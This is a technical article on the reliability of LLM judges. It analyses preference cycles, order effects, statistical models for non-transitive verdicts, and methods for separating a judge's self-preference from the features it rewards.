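Xu and colleagues tested two judges on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, with two calls per order at temperature zero. They averaged the judges' token probabilities into a win rate for each pair. Their main test used four sets of three chatbots, some far apart in ability and some close.

Xu and colleagues' main figures are 4–8% non-transitive triples for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These include triples with conflicting ties as well as cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any win rate between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so a triple counted as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. Even an exactly additive judge can produce such a triple. If its log-odds are 0.08 for A over B and 0.08 for B over C, they are 0.16 for A over C. The win rates are then 52%, 52%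 and 54%, which count as two ties and a win. Without the tie rule, only cycles count as non-transitive, and the rates fall below 3%.

| Chatbots in the set | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
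| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rates with the tie rule come from its strong order effect, since averaging its verdicts over the two orders left many win rates near 50%. Its low rate of true cycles doesn't make it a good judge, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer has no cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the order effect cancels, other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decide the comparison.

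Compared with showing each pair once in a random order, averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive triples by 17–44% but slightly increased those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge. Averaging probably replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo's confident, order-driven verdicts with near-ties, which counted as violations under the tie rule.

Order effects do not explain every violation. In the set of three close chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and one of these triples was a cycle. Of the triples for the other 588 instructions, 22 were cycles. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria are sometimes non-transitive when answers are similar. One triple in 217 is weak evidence for this, but it may understate how often the criteria are non-transitive, because requiring agreement between orders removes many of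 the close pairs on which cycles are most likely.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, win rates among 20 chatbots contained no cycles when averaged over all 805 instructions. When Xu and colleagues instead drew one call per comparison in a random order, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. The averaged win rates were also not quite additive. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the rates were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Small departures like this were enough to affect the leaderboard. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was the baseline. Comparing every pair of chatbots and scoring the results with a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

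Both judges date from 2023, so their rates are a poor guide to current models.

### Later results

Later studies report cycle rates from under 1% to 68%, largely because they count different things. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three calls per pair. When the judges compared coherence, the share of circular triples ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Yet 33–50% of documents had at least one cycle, which the paper presents as a hidden inconsistency. The share of documents is higher partly because each document has 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples were circular at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to Llama's 33%. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated in particular documents. On its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were circular,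 compared with an average of 14 for a judge choosing at random.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to questions and took the majority verdict of three calls. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline for a coin-flipping judge seems to be higher than 25% here. They call a triple untestable if B beats both A and C, because the third verdict cannot then create a cycle. If they left out every triple in which the first two verdicts rule out a cycle, the baseline would be 50%. They also fitted a logistic regression to nine features of the answers, such as coherence and completeness. The regression cannot produce cycles, and it predicted human preferences almost as well as GPT-4o (68% against 69%).

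The 68% comes from *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and describes Qwen2.5-Max. It is the share of responses that belong to any inconsistent group, not the share of circular triples. *ELSPR* also treats a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, so if A beats B in both orders but C ties with each of them, all three responses count as inconsistent. An additive judge can give the same result if its order effect is larger than the score gaps between A and C and between C and B, but smaller than the gap between A and B. For example, this happens with scores of 1.5 for A, 0.75 for C and 0 for B, and an order effect of 1.

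A judge with few cycles isn't necessarily stable from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients to treat first. They measured cycles with ζ and compared the rankings from two runs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. On 698 families, Llama 3 8B had fewer cycles than Qwen2.5 7B (ζ of 0.87 against 0.79), but Qwen's rankings were more stable (τ of 0.93 against 0.88). On all four datasets, Llama had the fewest cycles and Qwen had the most stable rankings, though the three models' τ values for the emergency patients were within 0.003 of each other. A judge can repeat the same cycle on every run, or follow a different consistent ranking each time, so an analyst has to measure both cycles and stability. Each run showed pairs in one random order, so order effects contributed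 to both measures.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed constant as they included more people. In an additive model with evenly spaced scores, the share should fall because more of the triples contain people who are far apart in the ranking, so they conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. But the constant share isn't evidence against additivity, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one fixed group. For any judge, a random subset has the same expected share of circular triples as the whole group.

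*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on newer models, but from moral choices rather than from judging responses to a prompt. Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of seven descriptions, and the models saw all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities from the first token, so sampling noise can't explain the cycles.

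Of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, 36 were consistent with a single ranking and 24 (40%) contained cycles. A judge choosing at random would rank seven items consistently about 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with consistent rankings in 10 of 12 cases, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 with 9. The order effect accounts for some of the cycles, since 8 of the 30 combinations of model and set had cycles in only one order. Another 8 had cycles in both orders, which are harder to attribute to order, though a strong order effect could create cycles among different descriptions each time.

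After averaging over all sets and orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok 4.1 Fast, this ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. This shows how averaging can hide cycles, although different descriptions can reasonably lead to different rankings. Likewise, the lack of cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates is weak evidence about its single-prompt verdicts, which are the data used to fit feature weights.

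Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on choices such as which joke is funnier or which city is larger. In nearly every case, the models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise around a single ranking would explain. The violations remained when they analysed each prompt wording and display order separately. This doesn't rule out order effects, because a constant preference for the first slot can create a cycle within a single arrangement. The analysis that combines both orders is better evidence, because with a constant order effect the averaged win rate still rises steadily with the difference in scores, so an additive judge would pass. An order effect could explain the violations there only if it varied from pair to pair.

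## What to fit when cycles remain after averaging

Suppose a judge compares three answers, A, B and C, that differ on three features, each scored from 1 to 3.

| | Correctness | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On each call the judge picks correctness, clarity or warmth at random and prefers the answer that scores higher on it. From best to worst, the answers rank ABC on correctness, BCA on clarity and CAB on warmth. A beats B on correctness and warmth, so it wins two thirds of their comparisons. B also beats C two thirds of the time, as does C against A. The judge has no order effect, and averaging more calls makes the estimates of these win rates more precise, but the cycle remains.

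A regression on these verdicts still gives every feature a weight of zero. The difference in correctness is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A. These differences sum to zero and all three win rates are the same, so no weight on correctness improves the fit. The same is true of clarity and warmth. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal. Singh and Davidov (2024) work through the same case in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* and find that a pure cycle among three items has no score component. An analyst would conclude that the judge ignores all three features, although one of them decided each verdict.

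With a more varied set of answers, the weights would be positive, because an answer that scores higher on every feature would always win. But the fit would still predict 50% for these three pairs.

### Several orderings in one judge

Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave somewhat like this judge. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and later from many annotators. A model may therefore contain several consistent orderings and switch between them from call to call. Majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking, as voting theorists have long known.

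The seven models in their experiment did four tasks with 50 items each. They chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. They compared every pair in both orders and under four prompts, which varied the wording and sometimes assigned a role, such as professional comedian. The options were labelled with random letters.

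To show that noise around a single ranking could not explain the models' violations of strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues first computed each item's average win rate. They then fitted a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the gap between the two averages. The curve could take any shape that never falls, so the test does not depend on the logistic formula. The gap in average win rates only approximates the gap in scores, and does so best when the scores are close together. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared the violations in these datasets with the real ones. In one real violation, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

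The excess remained within each of the eight combinations of prompt and display order, for all 27 tabulated model–task pairs. It typically ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral cases.

Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i preferred to j) = Σ π(k) · [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · σ(s(i, k) − s(j, k))]

The sum runs over up to five orderings. The model uses ordering k on a share π(k) of calls, and s(i, k) is the score of item i in that ordering. As before, α is the share of random answers, but each ordering now has its own α. The table gives the effective number of orderings in each fit. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, and two used in a 90–10 split count as about 1.4.

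| Model | Moral cases | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fit converged poorly.

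Some of the orderings seem to reflect distinct values. In human votes on the moral cases, the main ordering (59%) favors sparing children and pregnant women, and a second (26%) favors sparing high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering, which resembles the first. Other orderings look like persistent mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st in its main ordering and third in two others that together cover 41% of calls.

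The mixture also usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral cases, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The exact counts of orderings are less reliable, and those near 5 are close to the maximum the fitted model allows. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and it failed when random answers dominated. The fits also combine all four prompts, so an "ordering" could be the LLM's consistent response to one wording rather than something that varies from call to call.

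A mixture also cannot explain all the excess violations. Eight model–task combinations had an effective count of 1.00, yet all eight showed excess violations within every prompt and order. A single ordering cannot produce those violations, so they must have another cause, such as an order effect. None of the items were responses to a prompt, so the experiment shows that models can behave this way but doesn't measure how often judges do.

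Cycles from a mixture are also hard to detect unless each ordering is decisive. If the opening judge still picks one feature per call but gives it a weight of only 1 per point, A beats B with probability [σ(1) + σ(−2) + σ(1)]/3, or 53%, compared with 67% for the decisive judge. At 53%, the judge would need about 1,400 calls on that pair to put A's win rate two standard errors above 50%.

### The case for a single noisy utility

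Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that larger models have increasingly coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and pooled both display orders. They then fitted a model in which each event x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise, with standard deviation τ(x):

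P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(τ(x)² + τ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the probability of a cycle in a random triple fell below 1% in the largest. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed similar when the language, wording or option labels of the questions changed.

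Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted the same kind of utility to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fits predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average, and never less than 89%. But the utilities did not predict behaviour in other settings. When prompts promised an outcome as a reward for good writing, judges preferred text written for an outcome the model ranked highly to text written for a low-ranked one 51% of the time. When a prompt included a direct appeal to try hard, judges preferred the resulting text to text from the same prompt without the appeal 77% of the time.

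High accuracy is limited evidence for a single utility, because accuracy measures only whether the scores predict which option wins. The earlier judge, with win rates of 70%, 70% and 60%, violates additivity, but a single set of scores still predicts all its winners correctly.

Low cycle rates have a similar weakness, because preferences can have a cyclic part and still contain no cycles, as Singh and Davidov show. Suppose the scores put A one unit above B and B one unit above C, and a cyclic part adds 0.7 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The totals are 1.7 for A over B, 1.7 for B over C and 1.3 for A over C, so the ranking ABC holds. The cyclic part would create a cycle only if it exceeded 2, the score gap between A and C. Most gaps are probably large among events as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, and smaller among the 50 jokes or 50 cities in the mixture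 study or between two competent answers to the same prompt, which are much more alike.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply to Mazeika and colleagues. They rewrote 100 of the events as seven-step ladders, with each step adding more of whatever makes the event desirable, and compared every step with 30 fixed statements. If a model prefers each step to the one below, the steps' win rate against any given statement should never fall as the ladder rises. Across 16 model configurations, the models picked the higher of two steps 97% of the time when they saw them side by side, but on average only 59.5% of the win-rate curves never fell. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning off, the share of curves that never fell was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 41% for the full model.

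This measure is very strict, because a single small dip fails the whole curve, while a curve that stays at 100% passes. The lowest share, 10%, belongs to a base model whose curves were closer than average to a steady rise. A dip is also a cycle only if it crosses 50%. A fit with one score per ladder step predicted held-out choices well even though many of the curves contained reversals, so good prediction alone does not show that preferences are consistent.

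The mixture study and *Utility Engineering* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chawla and colleagues say their test rejects the Mazeika model, among others, but the test assumes that every item is equally noisy. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5 and noise of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 60%, and A beats C only 77%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, even though each item has a single average utility.

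Unequal noise can explain only some inconsistencies. Under the Mazeika formula, A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates, here 60%, because √(τ(A)² + τ(C)²) is never larger than the sum of the corresponding terms for the other two pairs. A rate clearly below that limit, after averaging over both orders, is evidence against any single utility of this kind. The rates of 70%, 70% and 60% above would break the limit. So would GPT-OSS's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, but they are one example from 19,600 triples. A systematic comparison would fit both the Mazeika model and the mixture from Chawla and colleagues to the same data. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley–Terry models, in which every item is equally noisy.

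### Cycles from a fixed weighted comparison

A judge can also produce cycles without switching between orderings. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described an additive difference model, in which a person compares two options one feature at a time and adds up the results:

log-odds(A over B) = Σ w(i) · φ(f(A, i) − f(B, i))

The sum runs over the features, and f(A, i) is A's value on feature i. This version treats the total as log-odds, whereas Tversky's determines only which option wins. The function φ sets how much a difference of a given size counts. It rises with the difference and changes sign when the options swap places. If φ is a straight line, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum and every response has a score. With any other shape, the formula may not reduce to a score for each response.

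The simplest other shape is the more-or-less coding that Cao and colleagues use, in which φ is +1, −1 or 0. Apply it to the three answers at the start, with a weight of 1 on each feature:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Warmth | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| B over C | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Each answer beats the next 73% of the time, and the preferences form a cycle. The weights stay the same, and the judge considers every feature on every call. With the actual differences instead of their signs, each row would sum to zero, because one two-point loss cancels two one-point gains.

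Other curves cause the same problem. In this example, each row contains two differences of 1 and one of −2, so the log-odds are 2φ(1) − φ(2), which is zero if φ is a straight line. If φ is tanh, which length-controlled AlpacaEval applies to length, the log-odds are 0.56 and each answer beats the next 64% of the time. If the judge responds to two-point differences but not to one-point ones, the log-odds are negative and the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

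If a judge's preferences form a cycle, giving each response a single score cannot reproduce them, but some weighted comparisons of features can. An analyst can still report that the judge gives correctness, clarity and warmth equal weight, if the report also states how the judge compares responses on those features.

Repeated verdicts may not be enough to tell which kind of judge produced a cycle. If the counting judge's weights are 0.69 instead of 1, each answer beats the next two thirds of the time, as with the judge that picks a feature at random. Stronger cycles can distinguish the two judges. At most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true in a consistent ranking, so the three win rates sum to at most 2 in any mixture of consistent rankings. The random answers in Chawla and colleagues' model cannot raise the sum above 2.

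If the counting judge has weights of 1.5, the three rates are 82% each and sum to 2.45, which is above the limit of 2 for any mixture of rankings. With ten independent calls per pair, five in each order, that sum would be about two standard errors above the limit. A sum below 2 is compatible with both explanations.

### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy replaces one weight per feature with a more complicated model. The table shows how many parameters each model has with ten features, and whether it can fit a cycle among responses to a single prompt.

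| Remedy | Quantities to estimate | Cycle on one prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 10 | No |
| Separate weights for four prompt types | 40 | No |
| Weights plus all interactions between two features | 55 | Yes |
| Mixture of three sets of weights | 32 | Yes, if the rates sum to at most 2 |
| Weights plus free score and cyclic terms | 10, plus up to 15 per prompt with six responses | Yes |

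**Separate weights for each prompt type** are the easiest option to explain. For example, they can show that the judge rewards warmth on requests for advice but not on factual questions. With four equally common types, each set of weights is fitted to a quarter of the data, so its standard errors are about twice as large. Separate weights can remove cycles that appear only when prompts are combined, but they can't reproduce a cycle within one prompt because each response still has a single score.

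Cycles are common when verdicts are combined across prompts. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) used quality scores that ten judges gave to individual answers, which cannot form a cycle on any one question. Yet when they grouped seven chatbots of similar ability and counted wins over five questions, 34.7% of the 3,600 resulting tables contained a cycle. With only five questions, some of these cycles are due to chance, but because combining prompts can create cycles, an analyst should look for them prompt by prompt before trying a more complicated model.

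The same approach works for other circumstances that might change a judge's priorities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits separate utilities for each deployment context. It sets the utility of "no change" to zero in every context so the scores have a common reference point.

**Interactions between features** can fit cycles on one prompt, but only if they involve both responses. Adding the product of a response's own correctness and clarity does not help, because that product is another feature of the same response. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, make the general point that measurements of individual items can explain only the part of preferences that scores already explain. Multiplying the difference in correctness by the difference in clarity doesn't work either, because the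 product stays the same when A and B swap places, whereas a preference has to change sign.

A suitable interaction is

correctness(A) × clarity(B) − clarity(A) × correctness(B)

If we subtract the average of 2 from every feature in the opening example, this term equals 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. A single weight of 0.69 on it reproduces the cycle exactly. A positive weight means that correctness helps an answer more when its rival is clear. Because the weight is shared across prompts, an analyst can estimate it even with one pair per prompt. The disadvantage is that the number of possible interactions grows quickly, from 45 for ten features to 496 for 32. It is safer to choose a few in advance, or to try a different φ for each feature, and check whether they improve predictions on held-out prompts.

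**Mixture weights** give each component its own list of weights. They can show, for example, that the judge goes mainly by correctness on 60% of calls, which may matter to users because each receives only one verdict. But they are hard to estimate. For closely matched responses, σ(x) is nearly 1/2 + x/4, so a mixture behaves almost exactly like a single judge with its average weights. A judge with a weight of 2 on correctness for half its calls and 2 on warmth for the other half looks like one with a weight of 1 on each. Only lopsided pairs distinguish the two, and a judge's errors and random answers have the most influence on those pairs. Chawla and colleagues also needed far more computing than an ordinary regression does, allocating four processor cores for 8 to 24 hours to each main fit.

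**A cyclic term** makes the fewest assumptions about where the cycles come from. In Okahara and colleagues' model, the log-odds are the sum of three parts:

log-odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + c(A, B) + β · x(A, B)

Here s is a score for whatever the features miss, c is a cyclic term, and x is a list of measurements of the pair, with weights β. The model attributes as much as it can to the features and the rest to s and c. Six responses to a prompt form 15 pairs, and unconstrained scores and cyclic terms together can fit any 15 log-odds perfectly. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a prior that pulls small cyclic terms towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged. They applied the model to dominance contests between animals, not to language-model judges.

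The result shows how much of a judge's behaviour is cyclic and on which pairs, but not why. It may not identify the responsible triple either. Singh and Davidov show that with four or more items, the cycle among one triple can also be written as a combination of cycles among other triples.

Leaving out the cyclic term can distort the remaining weights, even when every pair appears equally often. Okahara and colleagues point out that the distortion is worse for win–loss data than for measured differences, because an S-shaped curve relates score gaps to win probabilities. In the earlier example, where the score gaps are 1 and the cyclic part is 0.7, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives gaps of 1.05. Raising the cyclic part to 2 reduces the fitted gaps to 0.67. So a small cyclic part is fairly harmless in a balanced dataset, but a large one can shrink the weights by a third.

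A more compact version gives each response two numbers, x and y, and sets the log-odds of A over B to x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B). If y is 1 for every response, this is the ordinary difference of scores. In Liu, Chen and Yan's tables of seven chatbots, the compact form captured 89% of the squared log-odds. This is weaker evidence for the form than it seems, because the best fit of this kind always captures at least a third for seven items, and a plain ranking can account for much of the rest. Of the 1,249 tables with a cycle, only 103 still had one after the simplification. The method also needs verdicts on every pair, so it can't be used on a dataset with missing comparisons.

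## Separating self-preference from the features a judge rewards

Judges often compare text by their own model, or by a model from the same family, with text by others. If a judge favours its own text and its model also has a distinctive style, the regression has to divide one effect between authorship and style. Suppose a judge's own responses are always exactly a hundred words longer than their rivals, match them on every other feature, and win with log-odds of 1.0, or 73% of the time. If w is the weight on a hundred extra words and a is the weight on authorship, the verdicts require only that

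w + a = 1.0

A judge that rewards length and ignores authorship (weights of 1.0 and 0) fits the data perfectly. So does one that ignores length and favours its own responses (0 and 1.0), and so does one that penalises length but favours its own responses more strongly (−0.5 and 1.5). These judges differ on new responses. If two responses come from other models and one is a hundred words longer, the first judge picks the longer one 73% of the time, the second 50% and the third 38%.

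Leaving authorship out of a regression biases the length weight, but adding it doesn't help here because the authorship and length columns are identical. Showing each pair in both orders flips the sign of both columns together, so they stay identical, and repeating calls only gives a more precise estimate of their combined weight, 1.0. A weak ridge penalty splits that weight about equally, with about 0.5 for each, but the split depends on the units. If the analyst enters length in tens of words instead of hundreds, the same penalty assigns 0.99 of the 1.0 to length.

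Real features seldom overlap completely. If authorship and length have a correlation of 0.9, separating their effects takes roughly five times as many verdicts as if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many. Differences in quality that no feature measures are a worse problem, because collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't help.

### Two proofs of non-identification

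Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a model in which every response has its own free quality score s:

log-odds(A preferred) = s(A) − s(B) + c · (x(A) − x(B)) + b·z

Here x is a fixed feature of a response, such as whether the judge wrote it, c is the feature's weight, and b·z is the order term. Adding 0.3·x to every quality score s and subtracting 0.3 from c changes no predictions, because the first change adds 0.3 · (x(A) − x(B)) to the log-odds and the second subtracts it. The same is true for any other number. The verdicts can therefore determine the total s + c·x for each response, up to a constant, but not how much of it is quality and how much is bias. The order term doesn't have this problem because the display order can change while the responses stay the same.

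Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on verdicts from four open-weight judges and 48 pools of answers. In each pool they moved c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted everything else, and measured the change in log-likelihood. The change was 0.0000 every time, even in pools with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this, so the experiment mainly checks the calculation. The feature they varied was elaborate wording, but the proof covers any fixed feature, including authorship when there is only one judge.

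With several judges, authorship is no longer fixed, because a response by Llama comes from the judge's own family when Llama judges it but not when Qwen does. This may still not be enough. In the paper that introduces OSCAR, Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, each with one chatbot and one judge. Two quite different sets of values predict the same verdicts:

| | First set | Second set |
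|---|---|---|
| Scores of chatbots 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and −1/2 |
| Judge 1's favour for its own family | 0 | −1 |
| Judge 2's favour for its own family | 0 | +1 |
| Log-odds of chatbot 1, judge 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Log-odds of chatbot 1, judge 2 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If each judge is from the same family as the chatbot with its number, and both judges split their verdicts evenly between the two chatbots, the chatbots could be equally good and the judges fair. The same verdicts could also arise if chatbot 1 is better, judge 1 is biased against its own family and judge 2 is biased towards its own.

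The verdicts determine the sum of the two self-preferences, a₁ + a₂, which is zero here. If chatbot 1 is better by d, judge 1 prefers chatbot 1 with log-odds d + a₁ and judge 2 prefers it with log-odds d − a₂, so the difference is a₁ + a₂. An analyst who assumes that both judges favour themselves equally can then solve for d, a₁ and a₂, but there is little reason to expect two different models to have equal self-preference.

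### What a regression without free scores assumes

Most regressions on judge verdicts have no free score for each response, so they return a definite authorship weight with a standard error. This estimate relies on the assumption that any quality the features miss is unrelated to authorship. If a judge's true self-preference is 0.4, and its own answers are also better in unmeasured ways worth another 0.6, the authorship weight comes out near 1.0. The assumption is often doubtful because developers tend to choose strong models as judges, and strong models tend to write good answers.

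Keeping the free scores and adding a penalty leads to the same assumption. Xu and colleagues show that the penalised weight is close to the slope from a regression of s + c·x on the feature. So the fit counts everything that rises and falls with the feature as bias, including real quality.

The experiments show that the correction can help or harm. One used sets of 30 answers about the Moon, built from true and false statements. Half the answers were given elaborate wording regardless of accuracy, so wording was unrelated to quality, as the correction assumes. Five answers in each set were fully correct. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, removing the effect of wording raised the share of these that the fit placed in its top five from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and the same correction cut the share of top summaries recovered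 from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of responses. That range is too wide to serve as a rule for new data.

### Writing the same content twice

A better solution is to vary the feature while keeping the content fixed. Xu and colleagues wrote each set of statements in two versions, one terse and one with an authoritative-sounding but empty clause added to every statement. If both versions share one quality score, that score cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only c and the order term.

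The table shows the largest change in log-likelihood as c moves by up to 1 from its estimate. A fall of about 2 or more puts a value of c outside the 95% confidence interval. Both rows use the same verdicts.

| Number of contents, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One score for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

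The improvement comes from assuming that the two versions are equally good. This is reasonable for empty clauses, but harder to defend for real answers, where extra detail is often useful. The result also depends on how the analyst lengthens the text. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, yet it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. A weight estimated from one way of lengthening text therefore doesn't measure the judge's preference for length in general.

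An analyst can't change who wrote a text while keeping the text the same, but can separate authorship from a measured feature by editing the text. In the opening example, the analyst could delete a hundred words from each of the judge's own responses and have the judge compare the original with the shortened version. Both versions have the same author, so the log-odds of preferring the longer one give the length weight alone. If it is 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is due to authorship and unmeasured quality together. Deleting words is safer than having another model rewrite the response, which would also change the authorship.

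### Comparing judges on the same responses

In the OSCAR example, a third judge from a different family than either chatbot would show which set of values is right. It has no family effect, so it should choose chatbot 1 in 50% of comparisons under the first set and in 73% under the second. Its verdicts would establish the quality gap between the chatbots, and each other judge's self-preference could then be measured by how far its verdicts depart from that gap.

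This works only if the judges otherwise weight features the same way. Suppose judge 1 rewards length more than the neutral judge does, and models in judge 1's family write long answers. Judge 1 then appears to favour its family when it only favours length. Giving each judge its own length weight, as OSCAR does, accounts for this difference but not for differences in how judges weight unmeasured features.

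In Liu and colleagues' tests on real verdicts, adding only the family term reduced held-out log loss by less than 0.5% on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because the term affects a prediction only when exactly one of the two responses comes from the judge's family.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a crossed panel with one judge and one candidate from each of four families of open-weight models. They collected 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. No judge scored its own text, so the study measures how much judges favour candidates from their own family. A judge's support for a candidate is the average score it gives that candidate, after averaging over the two orders.

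To measure self-preference, Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and compared its support from its own family's judge with its support from the other three families' judges. Subtracting a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own would mix self-preference with candidate strength, because even a fair judge gives more support to a strong family. Across the four families, that difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' overall strength.

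| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

Before the correction, Qwen looked by far the most biased because it wrote the best answers, and Yi looked fair because it wrote the worst. After the correction, Yi and Qwen favour their own model families equally. The four judges favour their own families by an average of 6.7 points.

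In a logistic regression, the self-preference effect was 0.27 in log-odds, and 0.30 with controls for quality, length, style and family. For the invented judge, which has a weight of 0.4 per hundred words, an effect of 0.30 equals that of about 75 extra words. Adding human verdicts barely changed the estimate. On 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed, it was 0.37 without their verdict in the regression and 0.38 with it. The human labels were noisy, though, since the annotators gave the same answer on only two thirds of all the items.

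These figures probably understate the judges' preferences, because the verdict changed with the order in 55% of the pairs. Using only pairs with a stable winner raised the average from 6.7 points to 21.1, but this overcorrects, because filtering inflates preferences and here also changes the mix of judges.

A larger doubt is that the corrected measure captures anything that makes a judge favour its own family's responses more than other judges do, including a shared preference for some feature. If Gemma judges favour bulleted lists more than other judges do, and Gemma models write more of them, that preference counts towards Gemma's 8.4 points. The style control measured broad similarity between texts and did not isolate formatting or hedging. To report such a preference as a feature weight instead, an analyst needs to include that feature in the regression with a separate weight for each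 judge.

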